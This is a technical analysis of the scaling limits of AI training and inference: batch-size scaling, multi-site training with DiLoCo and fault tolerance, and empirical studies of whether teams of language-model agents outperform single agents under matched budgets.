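Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and defined the critical batch as the one that needs 20% more tokens than the most efficient batch. The critical batch barely changed with model size when the amount of text was fixed, but for a fixed model it grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens (the exponent was 0.47). Making a model deeper had the same effect as making it wider.

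Bergsma and colleagues used different data and training methods, and the older definition, with twice the minimum tokens. They found an exponent of 0.46 and, again, no dependence on model size. Both sets of experiments, though quite different, imply that 100 times as much text needs only about ten times as many steps.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reached a similar result with a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, batch size and number of steps. The formula assumes that model size and batch size act separately, which weakens this agreement as evidence. It does correct a flaw in the 2018 equation, which implies that the most efficient batch is a single token, whereas in practice very small batches also train worse. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model, from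 the critical one, which concerns the trade-off with efficiency. Schaipp found that the optimal batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57.

These results imply that large runs can use batches well above the assumed 4 million tokens. For 17 trillion tokens of text, Schaipp's formula gives an optimal batch of about 21 million tokens. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of 29 million with the coefficient Epoch AI quotes, or 38 million with the one Bergsma and colleagues quote.

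Epoch AI estimates that the growth in batch size Zhang and colleagues measured would raise the efficiency limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If depth also grew as in the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, the wall would move to roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That last figure is a very long extrapolation, from runs with tens of billions of tokens to one with about 300 quadrillion. Earlier results from the Chinese company DeepSeek imply that batch size grows even faster. Using those results, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the efficiency limit at 3 × 10³³ FLOP and the wall as high as 3 × 10³⁶. A single run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year.

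Better optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the parameters, allow even larger batches. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer ones, such as Muon and SOAP, account for how the parameters in a layer work together. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested all three at Nvidia on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were unsure whether methods of this general kind would ever be practical for the largest runs. Arcee has since used Muon to train Trinity Large with batches of up to 134 million tokens.

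### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a sparse model needs 20 tokens for every parameter, including the idle ones, it takes as many steps as a dense model of the same total size but does less arithmetic in each. The largest possible N stays the same, so the largest possible training run, measured in FLOP, shrinks in proportion to the share of parameters used per token. A model that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters can match the dense model's limit only if its batches are at least √32, or nearly six, times larger.

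Khona and colleagues explain why larger batches may suit mixture-of-experts models. If a router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives only about 3% of the batch, or about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through still receive the whole batch, so they determine how large the batch can usefully be.

Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, or about 1 in 31. Its largest batches are 34 times the size that Epoch AI assumed, well over the sixfold increase that a model this sparse needs. Together, these two changes raise the latency limit to about 7 × 10³² FLOP, about 35 times the original estimate. The Muon optimizer probably helped make such large batches possible, and nobody has tested whether they would work in a training run anywhere near that limit.

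Training runs of Trinity Large's size are far below the limit that delay sets. If Arcee had used batches of 134 million tokens throughout, the run would have taken about 127,000 steps. With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the delays would have added up to about nine minutes, or about five hours with batches of 4 million tokens.

### Reinforcement learning

The analysis covers training on existing text, but developers often follow this with reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Because the attempts don't depend on one another, separate groups of processors can generate thousands of them at once without exchanging data.

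The formula for the largest training run that delay allows fits reinforcement learning poorly. It assumes that the amount of data grows with the size of the model, but developers can choose how many tasks and attempts to use. It also assumes that all the arithmetic takes place in steps that every processor shares, but developers can add FLOP without adding steps by generating more attempts in each round.

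The sequential limit is instead the time that one round takes:

time per round = tokens per attempt × time per token + time to score and update

With 120 layers, two exchanges per layer and a latency of 9 microseconds, a model takes at least 2.2 milliseconds to write each token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 22 seconds, about 5,000 times as long as the shortest training step in the original calculation. Three months would allow at most about 360,000 rounds of attempts, or 36,000 if attempts were ten times longer. More processors would produce more attempts per round, but extra attempts at the same tasks eventually add little, much as extra tokens add little to a batch that is already large.

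Tasks outside the model can take far longer. If each attempt involves a day of running software or waiting for an experiment, three months allows only about 90 rounds, and faster links between chips would barely help. Developers can keep the hardware busy by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the new attempts come from a version of the model that hasn't learned from the unfinished ones.

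## Training one model at sites far apart

The electricity available at a site limits how many processors a developer can run there. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) cites projections that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than any power plant in the United States can produce. A developer who can't get that much power in one place could train a single model across several sites.

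### Why developers look beyond one site

The American grid has spare power, but it is scattered. Utilities build for peak demand, so some gas plants run only when demand is highest. The largest block of spare capacity that Epoch AI found was about 800 megawatts, at a Maryland plant that generates about 2% of its potential annual output. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to datacentres if their operators agreed to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

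Very large grid connections are much harder to get. In the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity power lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one huge customer because it might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for Meta's plans to train across several regions. Power, the grid and cooling determine where Meta can put its buildings, and therefore how far apart they are.

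Cooling gets harder as a site grows because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A single 10-gigawatt site cooled by water that warms by 10 degrees would need about 240 cubic metres of water per second, more than three times the average flow of the Thames through London. If the same load were split equally among 23 sites, each would need about 10 cubic metres per second. A site can cool the water and reuse it, but it then needs equipment to release all that heat into the air.

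These are obstacles of time and money, and some developers expect to overcome them. The datacentre company Crusoe has said that its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites while they can get the power, and to divide clusters larger than about 10 gigawatts among several sites.

If they do divide a run, data parallelism is the natural method, because the sites need one another's results only once per training step.

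### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. Together they would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs. In 100 days, the GPUs could train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as the largest known run in 2025.

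The time available for each step depends on the critical batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated the results of Bergsma and colleagues to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens:

steps = 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million

time per step = 100 days / 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

After each step, the sites must add up their gradients. Epoch AI allows about 250 milliseconds for this, or 5% of the step. Even if the chips did nothing else during that time, the run would take only five extra days.

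Partial sums travel round the ring in both directions until they meet, and the totals travel back. In all, a signal has to cover a distance equal to the length of the ring, which takes 24 milliseconds. Switches at the sites add less than a millisecond. Each link also has to carry 16 bits for every parameter, and Epoch AI assumes links of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second:

transfer time = 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

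The whole exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, and only about a ninth of that is signal delay.

No existing long-distance link comes close to 6 petabits per second. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth as much. But capacity on land is cheap compared with datacentres. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost about $290 million, mostly for digging, and the switches about $120 million. Together they would add less than 1% to the cost of building the datacentres, which is roughly $90 billion excluding about $150 billion for the computers.

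The batch size is a weaker point in the design than the price of fibre. The largest batches in Arcee's Trinity Large run had 134 million tokens, about an eighth of what Epoch AI assumes. At that size, each step would last 0.6 seconds, and the same data exchange would lengthen it by more than a third. The developer would need far more bandwidth or a method that exchanges less data.

### Round the Earth and to the Moon

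The same calculation shows how far apart the sites could be. The table uses the same 4.8-second step and 6-petabit links, and assumes that the chips are idle during the exchange. The Moon link is a laser through space.

| Network | Signal delay | Whole exchange | Share of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ring, 4,800 km | 24 milliseconds | 0.22 seconds | 4.5% |
| Ring round the Earth, 40,000 km | 200 milliseconds | 0.39 seconds | 8% |
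| Earth to Moon and back, 770,000 km | 2.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 57% |

Exchanging gradients over a ring round the Earth would exceed the 250-millisecond budget, but only because the data takes so long to send. Links with about four times the bandwidth would bring the exchange within budget. The sites can also hide much of the transfer by exchanging the last layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers. They can't hide the delay for the first layer, because its gradients are ready last and the next step uses them first. This would leave a delay of about 200 milliseconds, or 4% of the step.

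The Moon is too far away for this schedule. With only two sites, each could send its whole gradient directly to the other in one crossing, but that would take 1.3 seconds, five times the budget. For a 2.6-second delay to be only 5% of a step, the step would have to last 52 seconds, and 1.8 million such steps would take three years.

On slower links, bandwidth limits training long before distance does. One exchange for this model would take nearly 6 seconds over a cable like MAREA, longer than the step itself. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, the exchange would take 32 hours and the full run more than 6,000 years.

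### Letting each site train alone

Low-communication training avoids this problem by letting the sites work separately for many steps. Google DeepMind introduced a widely used version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps on its own text, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. These are the inner steps.
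3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called an outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser uses the average to adjust the starting parameters. This is the outer step.
6. Every site switches to the adjusted parameters and begins again.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so if earlier rounds lowered the parameter too, this round lowers it below 0.92. The DiLoCo paper reports that this optimiser produces much better models than plain averaging.

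Sites that exchange data every 24 steps instead of every step send a twenty-fourth as much in total, but they still have to send the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, spreads out the transfer by dividing the parameters into fragments. The 2026 experiments used 24 fragments, and the sites exchanged a different one at each step. They kept training while a fragment was being sent and installed the merged version two steps later.

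In one simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, data parallelism needed a link of 104 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, while DiLoCo needed 1.7 gigabits per second, or 0.43 if the sites rounded each number to four bits. In a separate test, rounding to four bits raised the model's error by 0.09%, while rounding to two bits raised it by 32%.

If this schedule worked for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, each site would send about 48 terabits per step. A link of 10 terabits per second could carry that, instead of one of 6 petabits per second. Each fragment would have two steps, or 9.6 seconds, to travel and return, which is long enough even for a site on the Moon. But the experiments used models thousands of times smaller, and a method that works with 5 billion parameters may not work as well with 72 trillion.

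Low-communication training doesn't raise the latency wall, because the exchanges within each layer still take place inside every site at every inner step.

### Carrying on when some sites fail

In the earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site still had to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in April 2026, removes this wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which has a complete copy of the model and never stops for the others. A separate program, the synchroniser, keeps a global version of the parameters and merges the learners' work into it.

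For each fragment, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, have reported. If there is time before the merged fragment is due, it waits a little longer so that slower learners can contribute. It then merges the copies, giving more weight to those from learners that have processed more text, and sends the result to every learner. A learner that has fallen slightly behind replaces its old fragments as new ones arrive. One that has been absent for longer first copies the current model from a healthy learner.

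Douillard and colleagues compare this with a trade-off in databases that keep copies of their data in several places. If the network between two copies fails, a copy can keep answering requests and risk giving outdated answers, or refuse to answer until the connection returns. A database can't guarantee both consistency (up-to-date answers) and availability (an answer to every request) while the network is broken, a result known as the CAP theorem.

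In training, consistency means that every chip uses the same parameters, and availability means that training continues when hardware fails. Ordinary data parallelism preserves consistency, so training stops when something breaks, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo preserves availability by letting learners sometimes use outdated parameters. This is an analogy, not a proof about training, and it makes the tradeoff look harder than it is. An outdated bank balance may be useless, but an update computed from slightly old parameters usually still improves the model.

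How training handles failures matters more as clusters grow, because failures become more frequent. Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* explains that when a machine fails in ordinary training, the others wait for its data until they time out, and the whole job restarts from its last saved state. A newer approach, elastic training, lets the job continue on the remaining machines. The interruption in Google's demonstration still lasted nearly two minutes, longer than the title suggests, mostly because the system had to find a replacement machine.

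If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters with this failure rate and calculated the share of their capacity that would do useful work.

| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One learner, elastic | 88% | 69% | 40% |
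| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

More learners help because a failure interrupts only the learner where it happens. Splitting 2.4 million chips among 16 learners gives each one 150,000. They achieve 86%, close to the 88% that a single elastic learner with 150,000 chips achieves.

These clusters were simulated. The team trained real models on thousands of chips and reduced the text per step to imitate the effect of failures in a larger cluster. The percentages also depend on the assumed failure rate and on recovery times of tens of seconds.

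### What happens to the quality of the model

Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners reduced quality only slightly when Douillard and colleagues used it to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures. Results for a mixture-of-experts model were similar.

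The set-up with 16 learners had the most useful computing time but produced a somewhat weaker model than the one with eight. In tests without failures on a 2-billion-parameter model, going from eight learners to 16 left the text score almost unchanged but lowered the vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. With failures simulated for 2.4 million chips, the text score fell from 54.6 to 53.4 and the vision score from 37.3 to 34.3.

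Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more text to reduce this loss, and they have some evidence for the effect of text. With eight learners, their 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on text than an ordinarily trained model after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). They did not repeat that comparison with 16 learners.

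Part of the difficulty is that the learners' outer gradients, the changes each makes to its copy of the model, point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel when averaged. The average of 16 changes is only about a quarter as large as each one. The team therefore averaged the size and direction of the changes separately, which raised the vision score with 16 learners from 28.2 to 33.6. Unrelated directions don't necessarily mean the learners learned different things, since random noise in billions of parameters would also produce almost unrelated directions.

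Merging too few learners at a time also lowers the model's scores. In a test on two kinds of Google chip, some learners ran much faster than others. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision, but slower chips held up faster ones and the system lost 16% of its useful time. When it accepted any single learner, the system lost no useful time, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short wait for other learners raised them to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no loss of useful time.

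This flexibility would suit sites that have spare power only at certain hours. In another experiment, four learners ran throughout and up to 12 more joined for part of the run, to simulate extra chips becoming available at night. For the same total arithmetic, the run took 62% of the original time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 80% with data parallelism, and the scores barely changed.

### Runs on real networks

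Douillard and colleagues also tested the method across real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one datacentre, because each exchange finished within a single step. Data parallelism between the same places was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team acknowledges that this comparison favours DiLoCo, because they used only the minimum bandwidth available and a developer planning a large data-parallel run would reserve much more.

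The largest runs in regular use cover much shorter distances. Epoch AI notes that Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several datacentre buildings. Based on the likely size of the run, Epoch AI guesses that there were two to four buildings close together, perhaps on one campus in Ohio.

Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but since Llama 4 it has run single jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings. Li and colleagues report that Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, runs pipeline parallelism between zones, and uses data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic leaves a building. For 99% of messages between buildings, the delay is at most 85 microseconds. Even if all of that delay were travel time, a signal could cover only 17 km of fibre.

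Meta has tested and simulated training over longer distances. Its engineers connected clusters of Nvidia H100 GPUs through spools of fibre up to 500 km long and reduced the number of links to imitate a crowded network. Data parallelism wasn't always the best method between buildings. With links at a sixteenth of full capacity, it was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism for a dense model with 17 billion parameters, but pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. Adding experts increases the number of parameters, and therefore the amount of gradient data that data parallelism has to exchange, but it doesn't change the size of the results that pipeline parallelism passes from one layer to the next.

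Simulations by Li and colleagues also show that delay can slow data parallelism when the exchange is badly arranged. In one simulation, 1,024 GPUs passed small pieces of data round a ring, with 62 exchanges per step. At a delay of 1 millisecond per link, equivalent to 200 km of fibre, waiting took up most of each exchange. Epoch AI's design avoids this by combining the gradients within each site first, so the ring between sites has only 23 stops.

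In May 2025, Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacentres 1,000 km apart and reported 96% of the throughput it had achieved at a single site. Nvidia sells equipment for such networks, so it had a reason to choose favourable conditions. The result is still plausible, because a round trip over that distance takes only about 10 milliseconds. The test shows that hardware can stay busy over 1,000 km, but not that a full training run would finish without trouble.

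ServerNews' *ИИ на селе* reports a claim by IOWN, a consortium founded by NTT, Intel and Sony, that training takes less than 1% longer with sites up to 3,000 km apart. In that test, the training data was at one site and the GPUs were at another, so the figure has little to do with dividing a model. Distance hardly matters in this arrangement because a computer can fetch text well before it needs it. ServerNews adds that operators usually try to keep their datacentres within 60 km of one another.

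Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes Covenant 72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that about 20 participants, each with eight GPUs, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Douillard and colleagues list its training method among the variants of DiLoCo. Clark considers the model comparable to good ones from 2023 or 2024. The run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's design. Clark wrote in *Import AI 439* (2026) that such projects may catch up somewhat but will probably never use more computing power than centralised runs.

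### Long networks in practice

Long links are less reliable than short ones. Li and colleagues found that traffic between Meta's regions lost packets, the small units in which networks send data, more than 20 times as often as traffic inside a building. With a common recovery method, the sender has to resend everything after the missing packet, which is a lot of data on a long link. Epoch AI estimated that its ring would need about one resend per exchange, adding around a millisecond. That estimate covers errors in the fibre but not packets dropped by crowded switches, so the actual delay could be longer. In a synchronous run, one slow link also delays all 23 sites.

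Building the network may be harder than paying for it. A ring through several states needs permits from each, and every site has its own regulations and must find skilled workers locally. Unlike a datacentre in one place, a scattered cluster can run only training methods that tolerate delay, so it would lose much of its value if developers found a better method that needed constant data exchange.

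### Whether the model itself is spread out

Every site in Epoch AI's design has a complete copy of the model, as does every learner in DiLoCo. Each copy processes text and computes gradients within one site, so the long links connect copies of the model, and no forward pass crosses them. Training produces one set of parameters, which can run in a single building.

Even the 72-trillion-parameter model would fit in a small fraction of the memory at any one of the training sites. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 144 terabytes. Each Nvidia rack in the design has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, so 11 racks could hold the model, and around 55 could hold everything needed to train one copy at ten bytes per parameter. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks. The design uses the other 22 sites to finish the run in 100 days.

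The training run as a whole is more tightly connected. With ordinary data parallelism, every site needs results from the others before it can begin the next step, so the run behaves as a single system with a latency ratio of about 0.005 (24 milliseconds divided by 4.8 seconds). But each step adjusts the parameters based on a billion tokens of text, and is not a step in a chain of thought. Decoupled DiLoCo loosens the connection between sites. With eight learners, there are nine slightly different models at any moment, one at each learner and one at the synchroniser.

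Some multi-site runs split a single copy of the model between sites. In the method that Li and colleagues describe for Meta's large jobs, each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest of a layer just before using it. When the slices are spread across several buildings, no building stores the whole model, although each GPU still does its own calculations locally. Pipeline parallelism between buildings goes further by putting different layers in different buildings.

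A successful training run across a continent is weak evidence that one chain of thought could run quickly across the same distance. During training, machines can process other texts while they wait for data from distant sites, but a model writing a single reply has no other text to process.

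## Dividing one problem among many copies

An operator can avoid most of the delay between regions by running a complete copy of a trained model in each one. Each copy writes its chain of thought locally and sends messages to the others. The links between regions then carry finished results instead of the numbers inside a forward pass. The drawback is that each copy lacks anything the others have read or worked out but not sent to it.

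### What has to cross between regions

Suppose Llama 405B writes a chain of 10,000 tokens, and a second site 5,000 km away has to take part or learn the result. The link carries 100 gigabits per second. Suppose also that each exchange inside a layer carries one token's list of 16,384 numbers, that the key-value cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, and that a summary is 500 tokens long. The table includes only time spent on the link.

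| What crosses | Data sent one way | Crossings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results within every layer | 124 gigabytes | 3.8 million | 26 hours |
| Results passed between two halves of the model | 0.3 gigabytes | 20,000 | 8 minutes |
| The whole key-value cache, once | 5.2 gigabytes | 1 | 0.44 seconds |
| A written summary | 2 kilobytes | 1 | 0.025 seconds |

The number of link crossings matters far more than the amount of data. Putting all 124 gigabytes on the link takes only 10 seconds of the 26 hours. The cache and the summary are quick to send because the first site works alone until it finishes.

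The second copy has the same parameters, so it can rebuild the cache by reading the full chain, which is only about 40 kilobytes of text. Sending the cache saves that computation but adds no information.

A summary takes longer to write than to send. At 760 tokens per second, the speed estimated earlier for Llama 405B on 128 fast chips, a 500-token summary takes 0.66 seconds to write, about 26 times as long as the crossing. Distance would matter more if copies wrote faster. At 10,000 tokens per second, a copy would write the summary in 0.05 seconds, and a signal would take twice as long to reach the far side of the Earth.

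A summary also leaves things out. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything one reasoner has read and worked out, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. An ideal reasoner with C therefore makes no more errors than one with only M. But real models overlook facts in long texts, and a good summary can help them. The comparison also requires one reasoner to hold all of C, which is impossible if a hundred copies have each read a different library.

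### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit in 1967 that applies even when messages take no time. If a share s of a task is strictly sequential and n copies divide the rest equally, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a task takes one copy ten hours, and one of those hours is sequential. Ten copies finish in 1 hour 54 minutes, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred copies are 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. No number of copies can make the task more than ten times as fast, because the sequential hour remains. Physical delay would change these figures very little. If the hundred copies stopped for a hundred round trips to the far side of the Earth, that would add 20 seconds to the 65 minutes they already take.

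Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, in which people use extra processors to do more work in the same time. If a job has one hour of sequential work and nine hours of divisible work for each of a hundred copies, the team does 901 hours of work in ten hours. This helps with a search that can always be extended, but it doesn't answer a fixed question any sooner.

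In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a search engine or code editor. Each task consisted of 20 small programming jobs. In one version 18 were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another.

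Teams gained most when the jobs were independent, as Amdahl's law predicts. With 10% of the work sequential, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the predicted limits on this version of the task, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short. When most jobs depended on one another, teams that received fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

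### Searches and derivations

Searching for and testing candidates is easy to divide among copies, because the result for one candidate seldom affects the work on another. For example, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports Anthropic's September 2026 statement that about 950 Claude agents had looked for unusual enzymes among more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* adds that the agents spent 21 hours picking out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for one of them. Anthropic said such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

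According to 24tv.ua's *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR*, the agents processed 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each. That is fewer than three per second for each agent if they all ran for the full 21 hours. At that pace, putting the agents on different continents would hardly have mattered. Interpreting the pattern and testing it in a laboratory were harder to divide.

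Scientists dispute whether the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Nobody has yet established what the enzyme system does. If earlier knowledge guided the agents, the search is weaker evidence of original discovery, but it still shows that hundreds of copies can divide this kind of work.

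A long derivation is hard to divide among copies because each step uses the result of the one before. If a hundred copies each attempt the whole derivation, they finish no sooner than one copy would, but it is more likely that at least one gets it right.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) identifies problems where one long chain of thought has an exponential advantage over many short ones. The task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. As a simplified illustration, suppose a route has 20 forks, and one branch at each fork soon reaches a dead end. A long chain can try a branch, go back and try the other, so it needs only a few extra steps per fork. A chain with no room to go back has to guess right 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts.

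Other experiments compared the two approaches using similar numbers of tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model without a chain of thought answered each turn of a long task many times, and the most common answer counted. Voting helped a little, but the model did much better when it used a similar number of tokens to reason step by step. *L1* (2025) trained a small mathematics model to control the length of its reasoning and found that voting among several chains was almost always worse than one longer chain.

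Some evidence also favours parallel reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave small models 16,000 tokens per mathematics problem. Several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers kept extending by telling the model to wait and think more. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that parallel attempts were more likely to include a correct answer than repeated self-revision using the same number of tokens.

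These results conflict less than they seem to. Telling a model to continue after it has reached an answer is a poor way to use a long chain, and can lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Parallel attempts work well when a single attempt has a fair chance of success and somebody can recognise the right answer, but badly when success requires more dependent steps than any one attempt contains.

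### One agent against a team with the same budget

A team usually does more computing than a single agent, so a simple comparison can't show whether cooperation helped. *PACE* (2026) warns that comparing a team with one attempt by one agent mixes the benefit of coordination with the benefit of extra tries.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving every arrangement the same tools, the same prompts and a matched reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

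- **Independent** agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralised** teams had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results.
- **Decentralised** agents debated with one another.
- **Hybrid** teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

The study covered nine models and six benchmarks, with 260 combinations in all. The table shows average success for one agent and the percentage change with the best and worst kinds of team.

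| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before an orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, each move changes what the player can do next. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, and only the third did useful work.

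Averaged over every benchmark and kind of team, the change was −0.3%. The most robust result was that teams rarely helped when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns, compared with seven for a single agent, and their messages used up so much of the budget that each agent had little left for its own reasoning.

Tran and Kiela found a similar pattern with questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, while five kinds of team scored between 33.3% and 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap nearly closed, with 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best kind of team. In a separate test, they replaced 70% of the question's text with random tokens. The team then did better than the single agent, which would be expected if teams help models that use their context badly.

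Better coordination can help a team of agents solve many more tasks at a similar cost. *AgentRadio* (2026) describes a method that keeps four agents aware of one another's work on long tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the team solved 62.1% of tasks at $19.45 per task, while taking the best of six independent runs solved 37.9% at $17.76 per task. Simply dividing the work among agents did no better than the independent runs, though it cost less than a third as much.

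The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela used small budgets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, let each agent work for 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up GPU programs and writing computer-checked proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted. They tested 100 agents working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. Team members shared a forum and had no manager.

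The ten small teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested one. On the only task that involved writing proofs, the best small team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. Proofs involve long arguments whose steps depend on earlier ones, but agents can still try different approaches and share the parts that work.

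Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If attempts have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts has an expected score of roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. For smaller N, exact values are better. The best of 100 attempts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. On a machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 agents. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts about 92 from ten teams. Cooperation raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost.

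A single team of 100 agents gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on a higher average score. But average scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in large teams copy one another until they all pursue the same solution. The researchers ran the large teams only a few times, and a better forum might help, since the forum's index didn't list every post in the largest teams. Even so, adding agents made these teams worse although no long links were involved.

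### Losses that faster links would not cure

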